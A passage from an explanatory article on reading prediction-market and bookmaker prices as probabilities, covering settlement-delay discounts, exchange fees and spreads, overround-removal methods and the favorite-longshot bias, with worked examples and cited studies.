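Log utility is a convenient assumption, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz also simulated traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the average belief. The gap grew when they doubled the spread and was largest for prices near $0 and $1. Prices moved toward 50 cents when traders were more willing to take risks than log utility implies, and away from it when they were more cautious.

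Data from real markets also suggest that the gap is usually small. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the average belief that would fit both numbers under 21 combinations of assumptions, and every result was between 54.2% and 58.6%. This is an easy case, since the models differ least near 50 cents.

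A harder test comes from a contest in which an average of 1,320 players per game entered win probabilities for American football games over four seasons, under a proper scoring rule. Market prices were close to the players' average belief. Where the two differed, prices tended to be further from 50 cents, the opposite of what Manski's model predicts. However, the players did not set the market prices, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz excluded the 40% of players who often answered 0 or 100%. The evidence still favors reading a price as roughly the wealth-weighted average belief, at least for events that settle soon.

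### A near-certain dollar for 96 cents

In Polymarket's contract "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?", No traded at around 96 cents for months. That looks like a 4% chance of his return, although hardly anyone disagreed about the outcome. Someone who spent $1,000 on No at that price would receive about $1,042 at settlement, a 4.2% gain for tying up the money for most of a year. The contract settled as No after traders had wagered about $3.3 million, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

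*Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year* (2025), a blog post written when Yes shares cost 3 cents on Polymarket, explains why nobody pushed the price down to 1 cent. Doing so would have meant locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%, less than US Treasury bills paid.

It is harder to explain why anyone bought Yes. Some buyers may have been joking, devout, or betting that Polymarket would settle the contract wrongly. The post favors another explanation, that Yes buyers expected holders of No to need cash later and sell at a loss to get it. This had already happened in 2024 with contracts on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky. They rose from about 0.3 cents in late October to about 1.5 cents on election day because holders of No wanted money for other bets. Yes buyers could sell for about five times what they had paid,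 even if nobody thought Harris had become more likely to win those states.

Polymarket also pays traders for posting offers, and commenters on *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year* noted that at extreme prices traders earn this reward only if they post offers on both sides. The 2026 version of the contract rose for another reason. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* describes a side market on whether the odds of Christ's return would pass 5%, which gave people a reason to push them up. So interest can't explain all of the 4-cent gap between the price of No and $1.

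### Estimating the discount

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, treat prices on Polymarket as discounted probabilities:

price = probability × D

D is today's value of a dollar guaranteed at settlement, and it falls as settlement gets further away. If an outcome is certain, the price is D. A price of 96 cents could therefore reflect a 4% discount, a 4% chance that the outcome won't happen, or some of each.

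To separate the discount for locked-up money from traders' doubt about the outcome, Gebele and Matthes selected contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, and dropped markets that later reversed sharply. For each length of time to settlement, they looked at the highest prices, assuming traders doubted those contracts least, and converted the gap between those prices and $1 into an annual return. Using only the highest price gave an average of 3.06% a year. Two looser cutoffs, which rely less on single outliers, gave 4.36% and 6.89%. These rates are too high if traders still had any doubt about the outcomes.

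For a contract priced at 90 cents with a year to run, dividing by D is the same as multiplying by one plus the annual rate. The corrected probability is 0.90 × 1.0306 = 92.8% at the lowest rate, 93.9% at the middle rate and 96.2% at the highest. Using the highest rate instead of the lowest adds about 3 percentage points, roughly as much as correcting the price at the lowest rate does.

Some of the wait comes after the event. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, and winners can collect after two hours if nobody disputes it. A dispute can lead to a vote, which takes longer. Gebele and Matthes found traders bidding 99.9 cents for contracts whose outcome was already known. A profit of 0.1% in one day compounds to 44% a year, so a small discount just before settlement can imply a high annual rate.

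If traders discount for delay, near-certain contracts should look more underpriced the further they are from settlement. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, Gebele and Matthes found that the gap between payoff and price grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days. Correcting for the discount reduced this growth by 48% at the lowest rate, 60% at the middle one and 88% at the highest. The reductions were similar, at 56% to 93%, when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to others.

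The 48% figure is the most cautious of the three. A higher rate removes more of the gap, regardless of its cause, and the 6.89% probably includes some real doubt. The dropped markets are also a concern. Suppose 100 contracts trade at 95 cents and five collapse. The price was right, but without those five, the other 95 all pay $1 and seem underpriced by 5 cents. Markets with longer to run have more time to reverse, so dropping the reversals could produce part of the pattern by itself.

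Adjusting for interest hardly improved the Brier score. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it lowered the score by 0.6%, from 0.1070 to 0.1063, and the squared calibration gap by 20%. That gap was only about 0.005 before the adjustment. Most of the score came from uncertainty about the outcomes, which the adjustment can't remove.

### The overpriced longshot

Applying the same correction to both sides of a contract gives probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If Yes costs 90 cents and No costs 10, the lowest rate turns them into 92.8% and 10.3%. Traders can exchange a Yes and No pair for $1 before settlement, so apart from fees and the gap between bid and ask, the two prices add up to $1 however long the contract has to run. They therefore can't both include a discount. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* makes the same point about markets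 with many outcomes.

If the near-certain side is too cheap, the longshot must be too expensive by the same number of cents. For a longshot with a real probability of q:

longshot price = 1 − (1 − q) × D = q + (1 − q) × (1 − D)

With a discount rate of 4% and a year to run, this gives:

| Real probability of the longshot | Price of the longshot | Price of the opposite contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8 cents | 96.2 cents |
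| 1% | 4.8 cents | 95.2 cents |
| 5% | 8.7 cents | 91.3 cents |
| 10% | 13.5 cents | 86.5 cents |

The right way to correct a longshot's price is to correct the price of the opposite contract and subtract the result from 1. A single recalibration slope doesn't work well, because the slope would have to be 1.54 for the 1% longshot and 1.18 for the 10% one, and it would have to shrink toward 1 as settlement approached.

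The formula does not work near 50 cents, where neither side is the longshot. Discounting two equally likely outcomes at 4% would price each at 48 cents, so the two prices would add up to 96 cents instead of $1.

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) avoids this problem by adding the delay before settlement to Manski's model for buyers of both Yes and No. Suppose traders want $1.05 at settlement for every dollar they put in today. When Yes trades at 90 cents, they buy it only if they think its probability is above 0.90 × 1.05 = 94.5%. They buy No only if they think the probability of No is above 0.10 × 1.05 = 10.5%, so they must put Yes below 89.5%. Traders who put Yes between 89.5% and 94.5% stay out.

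The delay therefore keeps out people whose probability estimates are up to 4.5 points above the price, but only those up to half a point below it. For most plausible spreads of belief, the market loses more buyers than sellers and the price falls toward 50 cents. At 50 cents, the market loses as many buyers as sellers, so the price doesn't move.

Page and Clemen tested the model on 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade. Contracts at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time, and the error was larger more than 100 days before expiry, as the model predicts. But the markets lasted only 205 days on average, so delay alone could explain a gap that large only if traders demanded a return of roughly 17% a year or more. The model also implies that a trader who wants $1.05 back for each dollar won't pay more than 95.2 cents for a contract, even one certain to pay out. People did trade at higher prices,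 and those prices were fairly well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders had motives other than profit.

A simulation supports the idea that the discount depends on people who want longshots for their own sake. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets* (Maresca, 2026), groups of ten AI agents traded a contract on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each agent had $10,000, was told to maximize its final wealth, and could also invest in a safe or a risky asset. The contract settled after four days in some sessions and after two years in others, and the safe asset paid 8% over the two years.

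Discounting a 95% probability at 8% gives a price of 88 cents, an error of 7 points, but the two-year delay increased the average error by only 0.72 points. For the likely side to trade at 88 cents, someone must pay 12 cents for the other side, which has a 5% chance, and an agent trying to maximize its wealth has no reason to do so. The agents mostly left the market instead. They held 17% of their wealth in contracts at the end of trading, compared with 75% when settlement was four days away. AI agents may behave differently from people, but the result fits the Jesus market, where No could trade at 96 cents only because somebody was willing to pay 4 cents for Yes.

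### Interest and conversion

Exchanges can reduce the discount by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi started doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, on selected long-running markets. In February 2026 the rates were 3.25% at Kalshi and 4% at Polymarket, according to Maresca.

Suppose a contract is certain to pay $1 in a year and earns 4% interest on its market value until then. A buyer who pays $1 for it ends up with $1.04, the same as from a savings account at 4%. A 50-cent contract with a 50% chance of paying out also has an expected return of 4%, because its expected payoff is 50 cents plus about 2 cents of interest. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that lending traders money against their positions, as the play-money site Manifold did, can't produce the same result, because a loan covers only part of the cost.

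In Maresca's simulation, paying interest cut the extra error from delay by 83%, from 0.72 to 0.12 points. It had a bigger effect on participation, raising the share of wealth in two-year contracts from 17% to 62%. Evidence from real exchanges is weaker. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and settlement rules.

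Interest removes the discount only if it matches what traders could earn elsewhere. The broker Interactive Brokers pays half a percentage point less than the federal funds rate, the overnight rate between US banks, according to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024). Someone whose alternative is the stock market may want a much higher return. The exchange pays interest on a position's current value. If a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, the trader earns interest on $250, not the $500 spent.

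In markets with several outcomes, Polymarket can also release part of the money early. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. No on A and No on B together pay $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise. That equals $1 in cash plus a Yes contract on C, so Polymarket lets traders exchange the two No contracts for those immediately. Traders who paid 98 cents for each No contract get $1 back at once and have 96 cents tied up until settlement.

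The more candidates there are, the more this helps. A trader can convert m No contracts on different candidates into m − 1 dollars in cash plus Yes contracts on all the remaining candidates. Suppose D is 0.96 and seven of eight candidates have no chance. In an ordinary market, No on a hopeless candidate would trade at 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes calculate that with conversion, the 4-cent discount is spread across the seven No contracts, which puts each at about 99.4 cents. On Polymarket, too, No contracts were generally closer to $1 in events with more outcomes.

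Conversion does not correct the price of the leading candidate's Yes contract, which would still trade at 96 cents in this example. The seven hopeless candidates' Yes contracts would cost about 0.6 cents each and make up the other 4 cents. Someone reading only the leader's price would see the same false 4% doubt as in the Jesus market.

### Position limits

An exchange can also limit how much each trader may hold. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices may be less reliable when something constrains trading volume. One reason is that traders at the limit can't bet more when they are more confident, so they resemble the traders in Manski's model.

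The effect depends on whether the limit applies to contracts or to dollars. If all traders buy the maximum number of contracts on the side they favor, the market clears when there are as many Yes buyers as No buyers, so the price is the median belief. With five traders who believe 55%, 60%, 65%, 90% and 95%, the price is 65 cents, although their average belief is 73%. The price would still be 65 cents if the two most optimistic traders had inside information and were certain.

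When a market limits how many dollars each trader can bet, a few enthusiasts can keep the price of a longshot high. At a price of 5 cents, $1,000 buys 20,000 Yes contracts but only 1,053 No contracts, so it takes 19 skeptics betting the limit to match one enthusiast who does the same. Limits also keep patient traders with plenty of money from correcting a price on their own. With a limit of $10,000 each, moving the Jesus contract from 3 cents to 1 cent would have taken more than 100 traders, all willing to wait until the end of the year for a return of about 1%.

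## Fees, spreads and bookmakers' margins

Exchanges charge fees, and traders who post offers set their buying price below their selling price. Small pricing errors can therefore persist, because trading to correct them would cost more than it earns. Bookmakers build their charge into the odds, so the implied probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to more than 1.

### The band of prices nobody corrects

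Kalshi charges most of its fees to takers, the traders who accept an offer already in the order book. The taker fee per contract is:

fee = 0.07 × p × (1 − p)

Kalshi charges takers, who accept posted offers, 1.75 cents on a contract priced at 50 cents and 0.33 cents on one priced at 5 cents. Makers, who post the offers, usually pay a quarter as much, according to a fee comparison by the trade publication InGame (2026). *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that since August makers have paid half the taker rate on most parlays, which are bets on several outcomes at once. Rounding can add a little more. In an example from Kalshi's documentation, a contract at 5.5 cents has a fee of 0.36 cents, for a total of 5.86 cents, but the buyer's balance falls by 6 cents.

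Suppose a taker knows the true probability and plans to hold the contract until settlement. Buying Yes is profitable only if the probability is above the price plus the fee, and buying No only if it is below the price minus the fee. At a price of 50 cents with a fee of 1.75 cents, the taker cannot profit by correcting the price if the true probability is between 48.25% and 51.75%. A one-cent spread, with a bid of 49.5 cents and an ask of 50.5 cents, widens this range to 47.75–52.25%.

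| Midpoint price | No-trade band, fee only | No-trade band, fee and one-cent spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 4.67–5.33% | 4.20–5.86% |
| 20 cents | 18.88–21.12% | 18.40–21.64% |
| 50 cents | 48.25–51.75% | 47.75–52.25% |
| 90 cents | 89.37–90.63% | 88.84–91.10% |

The band is widest in percentage points at 50 cents, but for longshots the error can be larger relative to the price. The error can go either way, so subtracting the fee from a price doesn't correct it.

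Traders who plan to sell before settlement need a larger pricing error to profit, because they pay the fee twice. Someone who buys at 50 cents and sells at 53 pays about 3.5 cents in taker fees and loses about half a cent.

Polymarket uses the same formula with different rates, and its makers pay nothing. Since November 20, 2026, the rate has been 0.05 for sports and elections, 0.01 for economics and weather, and zero for geopolitics. With no spread, the band at 50 cents is 2.5 points wide for an election and half a point wide for an inflation figure. Before that date, Polymarket charged 0.04 for politics and 0.05 for economics, so the band for inflation was five times as wide.

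Makers can correct some errors that takers leave alone. A maker on Kalshi pays a fee of only 0.44 cents at a price of 50 cents and doesn't have to cross the spread. But posting an offer is risky, because news may arrive and someone may accept the offer before the maker can withdraw it. How Gambling Works' *Kalshi's Favorite Lie* argues that the taker fee protects makers whose prices are wrong by a cent or two. Competition between makers can still remove such errors in a busy market, so the band covers the errors that takers won't correct, and the typical error may be smaller.

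### Four prices in a thin market

Suppose a contract on a local election last traded at 62 cents yesterday. Today the highest bid is 48 cents and the lowest ask is 58 cents, so the midpoint is 53 cents. Any of these four numbers might appear as the probability. InGame reports typical spreads of 1–2 cents in busy markets and 5–10 cents or more in thin ones, so the 10-cent spread in this example is not extreme for a thin market.

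The price of the last trade may be out of date, and it depends on whether the buyer or the seller was impatient. If the bid stays at 48 cents and the ask at 58 cents, an impatient buyer will trade at 58 and an impatient seller at 48, even if nobody has changed their mind about the election. The bid and the ask are current, but each may come from one person who wants to trade only ten contracts.

The midpoint is a reasonable estimate if makers place their bids and asks at equal distances from their own probability estimates, which they can't always do near zero. If a nearly impossible event has an ask of 4 cents and no bids, counting the missing bid as zero gives a midpoint of 2 cents, which is only half of one seller's ask.

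Switching between these measures can also move the displayed price. Polymarket displays the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, so it would show 53 cents in this example. If the seller at 58 cents withdrew and the next ask was 59 cents, the display would jump to yesterday's 62 cents without any trade.

At Kalshi's taker rate, someone who thinks the probability is between 46.3% and 59.7% has no reason to accept either offer. The midpoint is usually the best single forecast in such a market, but the range around it is more than 13 points wide.

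### What fees do to the price

*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) adds fees to a model of a prediction market. Traders in the model have log utility, their beliefs are centered on the true probability, and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. Without fees, the price therefore equals the average belief, which is the true probability.

A fee of F on every Yes and No contract keeps out traders whose beliefs are within F of the price. As Whelan points out, these are the people with the most accurate beliefs. The others buy the following numbers of contracts, where q is a trader's belief:

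Yes contracts = wealth × (q − p − F) ÷ ((p + F)(1 − p − F))

No contracts = wealth × (p − q − F) ÷ ((p − F)(1 − p + F))

At a price of 50 cents, the two denominators are equal, so purchases still balance at the true probability. At 10 cents with a 1-cent fee, the denominator is 0.0979 for a Yes buyer and 0.0819 for a No buyer. The Yes buyer therefore buys 16% fewer contracts than an equally wealthy No buyer whose belief is just as far from the price, and the price has to fall for purchases to balance.

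Equal trading fees leave the price close to the true probability, except for longshots and near-certainties. One abstract of the working paper describes the price as unchanged, but the equations support only this weaker result.

A fee on winnings also pushes longshot prices down, because a winning longshot has more winnings to tax. The published version, *On prices and returns in commercial prediction markets* (2023), adds a charge proportional to the price paid, which pushes them up. Solving the model for an event with a true probability of 5%, and beliefs spread evenly from 0.25% to 9.75%, gives:

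| Fee on both sides | Price of Yes | Yes buyers' average loss | No buyers' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 cents | 0% | 0% |
| 1 cent per contract | 4.61 cents | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Kalshi's formula at 0.07 | 4.86 cents | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 7% of winnings | 4.92 cents | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 2% of the price paid | 5.50 cents | 10.8% | 1.4% |

Longshot buyers lose a larger percentage of their money under every type of fee, even when the price is below the true probability. With the 1-cent fee, they pay 5.61 cents in total for a contract worth 5 cents, while the other side pays 96.39 cents for a contract worth 95 cents. Losses on longshots therefore don't by themselves show that their prices are too high.

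InGame reports that makers on Kalshi once paid a flat fee of 0.25 cents per contract in some markets, a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract. Kalshi replaced it with the current formula, which charges much less at extreme prices.

The model also applies to delay, discussed in the previous section. Wanting a 2% return for waiting affects a trader's decisions in the same way as a 2% charge on the price, so delay also makes longshots too expensive. The published paper instead compares delay to a fee on winnings, which makes longshots too cheap. It suggests that Page and Clemen got the opposite result because their traders are risk-neutral and stake all their wealth. But delay ties up the stake as well as postponing the winnings, so the charge on the price is the closer match.

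Fees can't explain why longshots were overpriced on Intrade. Page and Clemen's data seem to come mainly from years when Intrade charged a fixed fee per contract, which should have made longshots slightly too cheap.

Whelan's assumption that both sides pay the same fee no longer fits the large exchanges. If every Yes buyer on Kalshi were a taker and every No buyer a maker, then at a price of 50 cents the Yes side would pay a fee of 1.75 cents and the No side would pay 0.44 cents. In Whelan's model, these fees would push the price about 0.7 cents below the true probability. The effect would be smaller if takers bought both Yes and No.

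### Bookmakers' odds

Decimal odds are the amount a winning $1 bet returns, including the stake. The implied probability is 1 divided by the odds. If a bookmaker offers 1.25 on the favorite in a tennis match and 3.75 on the outsider, the implied probabilities are 0.800 and 0.267. They add up to 1.067, and the 0.067 above 1 is the overround.

Yes and No prices on an exchange can also add up to more than $1. In the Kalshi order book described earlier, the lowest asks were 74 cents for Yes and 29 cents for No, which add up to $1.03. ForecastEx, an exchange run by Interactive Brokers, includes its fee in the price, so a matched Yes and No cost $1.01 together. A bookmaker publishes only the equivalent of the asks, so there is no midpoint to use. Turning the odds into probabilities requires an assumption about how the bookmaker divided the margin between the outcomes.

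**Proportional normalization** divides each implied probability by the total. This gives 0.800 / 1.067 = 0.750 for the favorite and 0.267 / 1.067 = 0.250 for the outsider. This assumes that both bets lose the same percentage on average, here 6.25%.

**The power method** raises each implied probability to the same power k and chooses k so that the results add up to 1. The total is 1.016 with k = 1.1 and 0.970 with k = 1.2, so the answer lies between them. At k = 1.134, the probabilities are 0.777 and 0.223. (Changing a language model's temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but rescales them afterwards.)

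With two outcomes, the power method is the same as proportional normalization followed by recalibration with a slope of k. The log odds of 0.750 are 1.099, and multiplying them by k = 1.134 gives 1.245, the log odds of 0.777. Because k depends only on the bookmaker's odds, it may differ from the slope estimated from past results.

**Shin's method** comes from a model that economist Hyun Song Shin developed in the early 1990s. In the model, a share z of the money comes from insiders who know the result and bet on the winner. The rest comes from people who bet on each outcome in proportion to its true probability. Insiders cost the bookmaker more when a longshot wins, because each dollar they bet pays out more. The bookmaker therefore adds a larger percentage to a longshot's implied probability than to a favorite's.

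Let rᵢ be the implied probability of outcome i, R the total of the r's, and pᵢ the true probability. If outcome i wins, the winning bets make up z + (1 − z)pᵢ of the money, and each dollar of them returns 1/rᵢ. Choosing the odds that minimize the expected payout for a given R, and assuming that competition reduces the bookmaker's expected profit to zero, gives:

rᵢ² ÷ R = z × pᵢ + (1 − z) × pᵢ²

Solving this quadratic equation for pᵢ gives:

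pᵢ = (√(z² + 4(1 − z) × rᵢ² ÷ R) − z) ÷ (2(1 − z))

The last step is to find the z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the tennis match, z = 0.05 gives a total of 1.009 and z = 0.10 gives 0.985. The total is 1 at z = 0.068, which gives probabilities of 0.767 and 0.233.

| Method | Favorite | Outsider | Average loss on favorite | Average loss on outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 75.0% | 25.0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
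| Shin | 76.7% | 23.3% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Power | 77.7% | 22.3% | 2.9% | 16.2% |

With only two outcomes, Shin's method amounts to subtracting half the overround from each implied probability, so 0.800 becomes 0.800 − 0.033 = 0.767. The same subtraction turns the Kalshi asks of 74 and 29 cents into 72.5 and 27.5 cents, which are the midpoints. The midpoint of a Yes/No market is therefore the same as the Shin estimate, even if there are no insiders.

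The value of z is poor evidence of insider betting. How Gambling Works describes a bookmaker who asks customers to risk $110 to win $100 on either side of an even contest. Each side has an implied probability of 52.4%, and Shin's method gives z = 0.048, which equals the overround. If the bookmaker raised the margin to pay for advertising, z would rise even if there were no more insiders.

### Which method works best

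All three methods give coherent probabilities, so only match results can show which is best calibrated. Erik Štrumbelj's *On determining probability forecasts from betting odds* (2014) found that Shin's method gave more accurate forecasts than proportional normalization or regression models, although its advantage was smaller in larger betting markets. It also found that odds from betting exchanges were not always the best source of forecasts, especially in small markets.

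Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram also tested the power method in *Adjusting Bookmaker's Odds to Allow for Overround* (2017), using three large datasets from different sports. It did better than proportional normalization in all three, and matched or beat Shin's method. The results of both studies favor methods that reduce the implied probabilities of outsiders by a larger percentage than those of favorites. They are not specific evidence for Shin's insider explanation, since the same pattern would appear if bettors liked outsiders and accepted worse odds on them.

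The choice of method for removing the bookmaker's margin makes the most difference for big outsiders. With decimal odds of 1.04 and 12, the outsider's implied probability is 8.3%. Proportional normalization reduces it to 8.0%, Shin's method to 6.1% and the power method to 4.7%. In an even contest, all three methods give 50%.

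## The favorite-longshot bias and how it varies

The favorite-longshot bias is a pattern in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Richard Griffith described it in American horse racing in 1949, and researchers have since found it in most racing data they have examined. Delay before settlement can't explain the bias at the racetrack, because bets there settle within minutes.

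On the log odds scale, the bias is a recalibration slope above 1. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.2, prices compare with true frequencies as follows:

| Price | True frequency | Error in points | Buyer's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 2.8% | −2.2 | −43% |
| 20 cents | 15.9% | −4.1 | −20% |
| 50 cents | 50.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 80 cents | 84.1% | +4.1 | +5% |
| 95 cents | 97.2% | +2.2 | +2% |

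The 5-cent contract and the 95-cent contract on the other side are both mispriced by 2.2 percentage points, but buyers of the 5-cent contract lose 43% on average, while buyers of the 95-cent contract gain 2%. Studies of the bias usually report returns, which make a small error in a low price look large.

### Taste for risk or misjudged chances

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on horses at random lost 23% of the stake, mostly because the track keeps a cut. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, and betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%.

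One explanation is that bettors know the chances and like risk, so they accept a worse average return for the possibility of a big win. Another is that they don't care about risk but overestimate small chances. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a formula from the economist Drazen Prelec fits the second explanation well:

perceived probability = exp(−(−ln p)^0.928)

Suppose bettors perceive a true probability of 1% as 1.6%, and 50% as 49%. A taste for risk of the right strength would produce exactly the same odds. As with the recession contract, we can't tell from the odds on the winner alone whether bettors are misjudging the probabilities or acting on their attitudes to risk.

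Snowberg and Wolfers used compound bets to distinguish between the explanations. One such bet is the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in order. Suppose horse A is at 4/1, which means a winning $1 bet makes a $4 profit and the implied probability is 20%. Horse B is at 9/1, which implies 10%.

If bettors misjudge chances one step at a time, they give A a 20% chance of winning and B a 10% chance. If A wins, the other horses share the remaining 80%, so B's chance of coming second is 10/80 = 12.5%. The product is 2.5%, or odds of 39/1. Bettors who like risk would instead know the true chance of the combination, about 2.0% according to Prelec's formula, and would pay the same for it as for a single horse with that chance. This gives odds of about 34/1, ignoring the track's cut. The actual odds on such exactas averaged 39/1. For B then A, the step-by-step calculation gives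 44/1, which was also the actual average.

Across 197,551 exactas, the misjudgment model came closer than the risk model to the actual price 58% of the time. Its average error was 28%, compared with 34% for the risk model. For trifectas, which require picking the first three horses in order, the misjudgment model was closer 71% of the time.

An average error of 28% still leaves a lot unexplained. The test also assumes that bettors judge a compound bet step by step. If they instead misjudged the chance of the whole ticket at once, they would produce the same prices as people who like risk. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore have good evidence against a taste for risk combined with accurate beliefs, but weaker evidence about how bettors think.

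### Private information and disagreement

The bias can also appear when bettors neither like risk nor misjudge anything. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, consider parimutuel betting, in which winners share all the money bet. Two horses are equally likely to win, and each bettor has a private tip that is right two times out of three. Everyone bets $1 on the horse their tip favors, without seeing the other bets.

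Each tip for a horse doubles its odds of winning, and tips for opposite horses cancel out. With four bettors and three bets on one horse, two tips are left over after canceling. The horse's odds are therefore 4 to 1, or 80%, although it has only 75% of the money. The same calculation for other numbers of bettors gives:

| Bettors | Bets on the favorite | Favorite's share of the money | Favorite's true probability |
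|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 80% |
| 12 | 8 | 67% | 94% |

With two bettors, the bias is reversed because luck in their tips exaggerates the favorite's share of the money. With many bettors, luck averages out, so even a modest lead in money is strong evidence for the favorite. In a lottery, nobody has any information, so popular numbers always have a lower average payout, however many people play.

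This mechanism requires people to bet before they know the final odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, point out that the bias would vanish if bettors could revise their bets after seeing those odds. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket can see the price and respond to it, so Le rules out this version for exchanges.

*Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of eight people with private information bet one after another. The bias appeared when they only placed bets, and disappeared when the same people also had to estimate each outcome's probability. Part of the bias may therefore come from bettors not working out what the odds and earlier bets imply.

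A later model, from Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (2009), does fit exchanges. It assumes that traders start with different opinions, can stake only a limited amount, and learn everything the price reveals. Suppose their opinions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the price starts at 50 cents. Then news arrives that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each trader multiplies their odds by four, so someone who started at 50% moves to 80%.

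The price rises only to 66.7 cents, because the share of the money on Yes must equal the price, as in Manski's model. At 66.7 cents, everyone whose initial estimate was above 33.3% buys Yes, and they have two-thirds of the money. On the log odds scale, the price has moved half as far as the news justified. If 50% was the right starting point, the recalibration slope is 2.

Stronger disagreement makes this underreaction worse, as Ottaviani and Sørensen confirm in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (2015). The model therefore predicts a larger bias in markets on divisive subjects. If the bias came instead from a fixed taste for risk, or a fixed tendency to misjudge small chances, it should distort the prices of equally likely events by the same amount on any subject.

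### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studies 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. It uses the last price before each market closed and, where available, the prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. This gives 313,972 prices, counting the Yes and No sides separately.

Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of the stake on average, while those above 50 cents earned a small profit. A straight line fitted to the errors on the Yes side is:

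win rate − price = −1.74 + 0.034 × price (in cents)

This makes a 5-cent contract about 1.6 points too expensive and a 95-cent contract about 1.5 points too cheap, a recalibration slope of roughly 1.13 at those prices. Such a small error can produce a 60% average loss because one point is the full price of a 1-cent contract but only a tenth of the price of a 10-cent one.

Kalshi records the maker and taker in every trade. After fees, makers lost 9.6% on average and takers lost 31.5%. These averages count a 2-cent contract as much as a 98-cent one, so they aren't the share of their money that traders lost as a group. Takers bought 57% of the contracts costing 10 cents or less. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

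Fees can't be the main cause, because makers paid none in this period and still lost money on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which the traders with the most extreme opinions become takers. Disagreement explains why takers do worse than makers, but the model reproduces makers' losses on longshots only if traders also slightly overestimate low probabilities.

Thin trading isn't the main cause either. Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in all of them. It was somewhat stronger in the most thinly traded group and barely differed among the others. The bias may be fading, since the coefficient, 0.034 overall, fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025.

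### Three averages of the same Polymarket trades

Polymarket groups related contracts under one event, such as an election with a separate contract for each candidate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what buyers would have earned by holding to settlement, before fees. For purchases below 10 cents, the answer depends on what gets equal weight:

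| Equal weight for each | Average return | 95% interval | Win rate minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

(In the first row, the last column gives equal weight to each share bought instead of each dollar.)

A made-up example with three events shows how the sign can change:

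| Event | Contracts | Total spent on longshots | Return on each contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $100 | +50% |
| B | 8 | $100 | −10% |
| C | 1 | $800 | −25% |

The average return across events is (50 − 10 − 25) / 3 = +5%. The average across contracts is (50 − 8 × 10 − 25) / 10 = −5.5%, because event B counts eight times. The return on all the money is ($50 − $10 − $200) / $1,000 = −16%, because most of it went into event C.

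In the real data, longshots did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most money. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every event equal weight, instead of every contract, the return on longshots rose by 10.3 percentage points. Weighting events by the money spent on longshots then lowered it by 23.4 points. How they weighted contracts within an event made almost no difference.

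Which of the three averages to use depends on the purpose. The dollar average describes what happened to gamblers' money, although its interval includes zero. The contract average better suits someone who looks up a single contract.

Returns can also mislead about probabilities. Averaged across contracts, longshots lost 6.3% even though they won slightly more often than their prices implied. Suppose one group of contracts costs 1 cent and wins 0.5% of the time, and an equally large group costs 9 cents and wins 10% of the time. The first group returns −50% and the second +11%, so the average loss is about 19%, even though the win rates average 0.25 percentage points above the prices.

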